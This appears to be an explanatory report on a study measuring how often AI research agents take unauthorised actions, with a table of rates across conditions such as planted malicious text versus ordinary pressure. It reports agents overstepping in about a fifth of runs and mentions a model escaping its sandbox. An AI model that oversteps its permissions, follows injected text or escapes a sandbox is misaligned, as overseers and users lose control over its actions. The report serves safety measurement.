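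Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and the rate among successful runs was almost the same as the overall rate, at 19.1%.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would and would not cause direct harm | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious text and ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
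| Agent did and did not ask the user before finishing | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when the researchers planted malicious text to mislead them, so protecting a research agent from attackers would leave much of the problem in place. Agents that first asked the user overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and subjects. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not have caused the reduction.

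The overall rate does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task was based on a known way they do so or a variation on one. The test could also miss unauthorised actions that the researchers had not listed in advance. It covered ten areas, including software, finance and healthcare, but not scientific research. Each run was limited to five minutes, whereas OpenAI's model needed an hour to get out of the sandbox.
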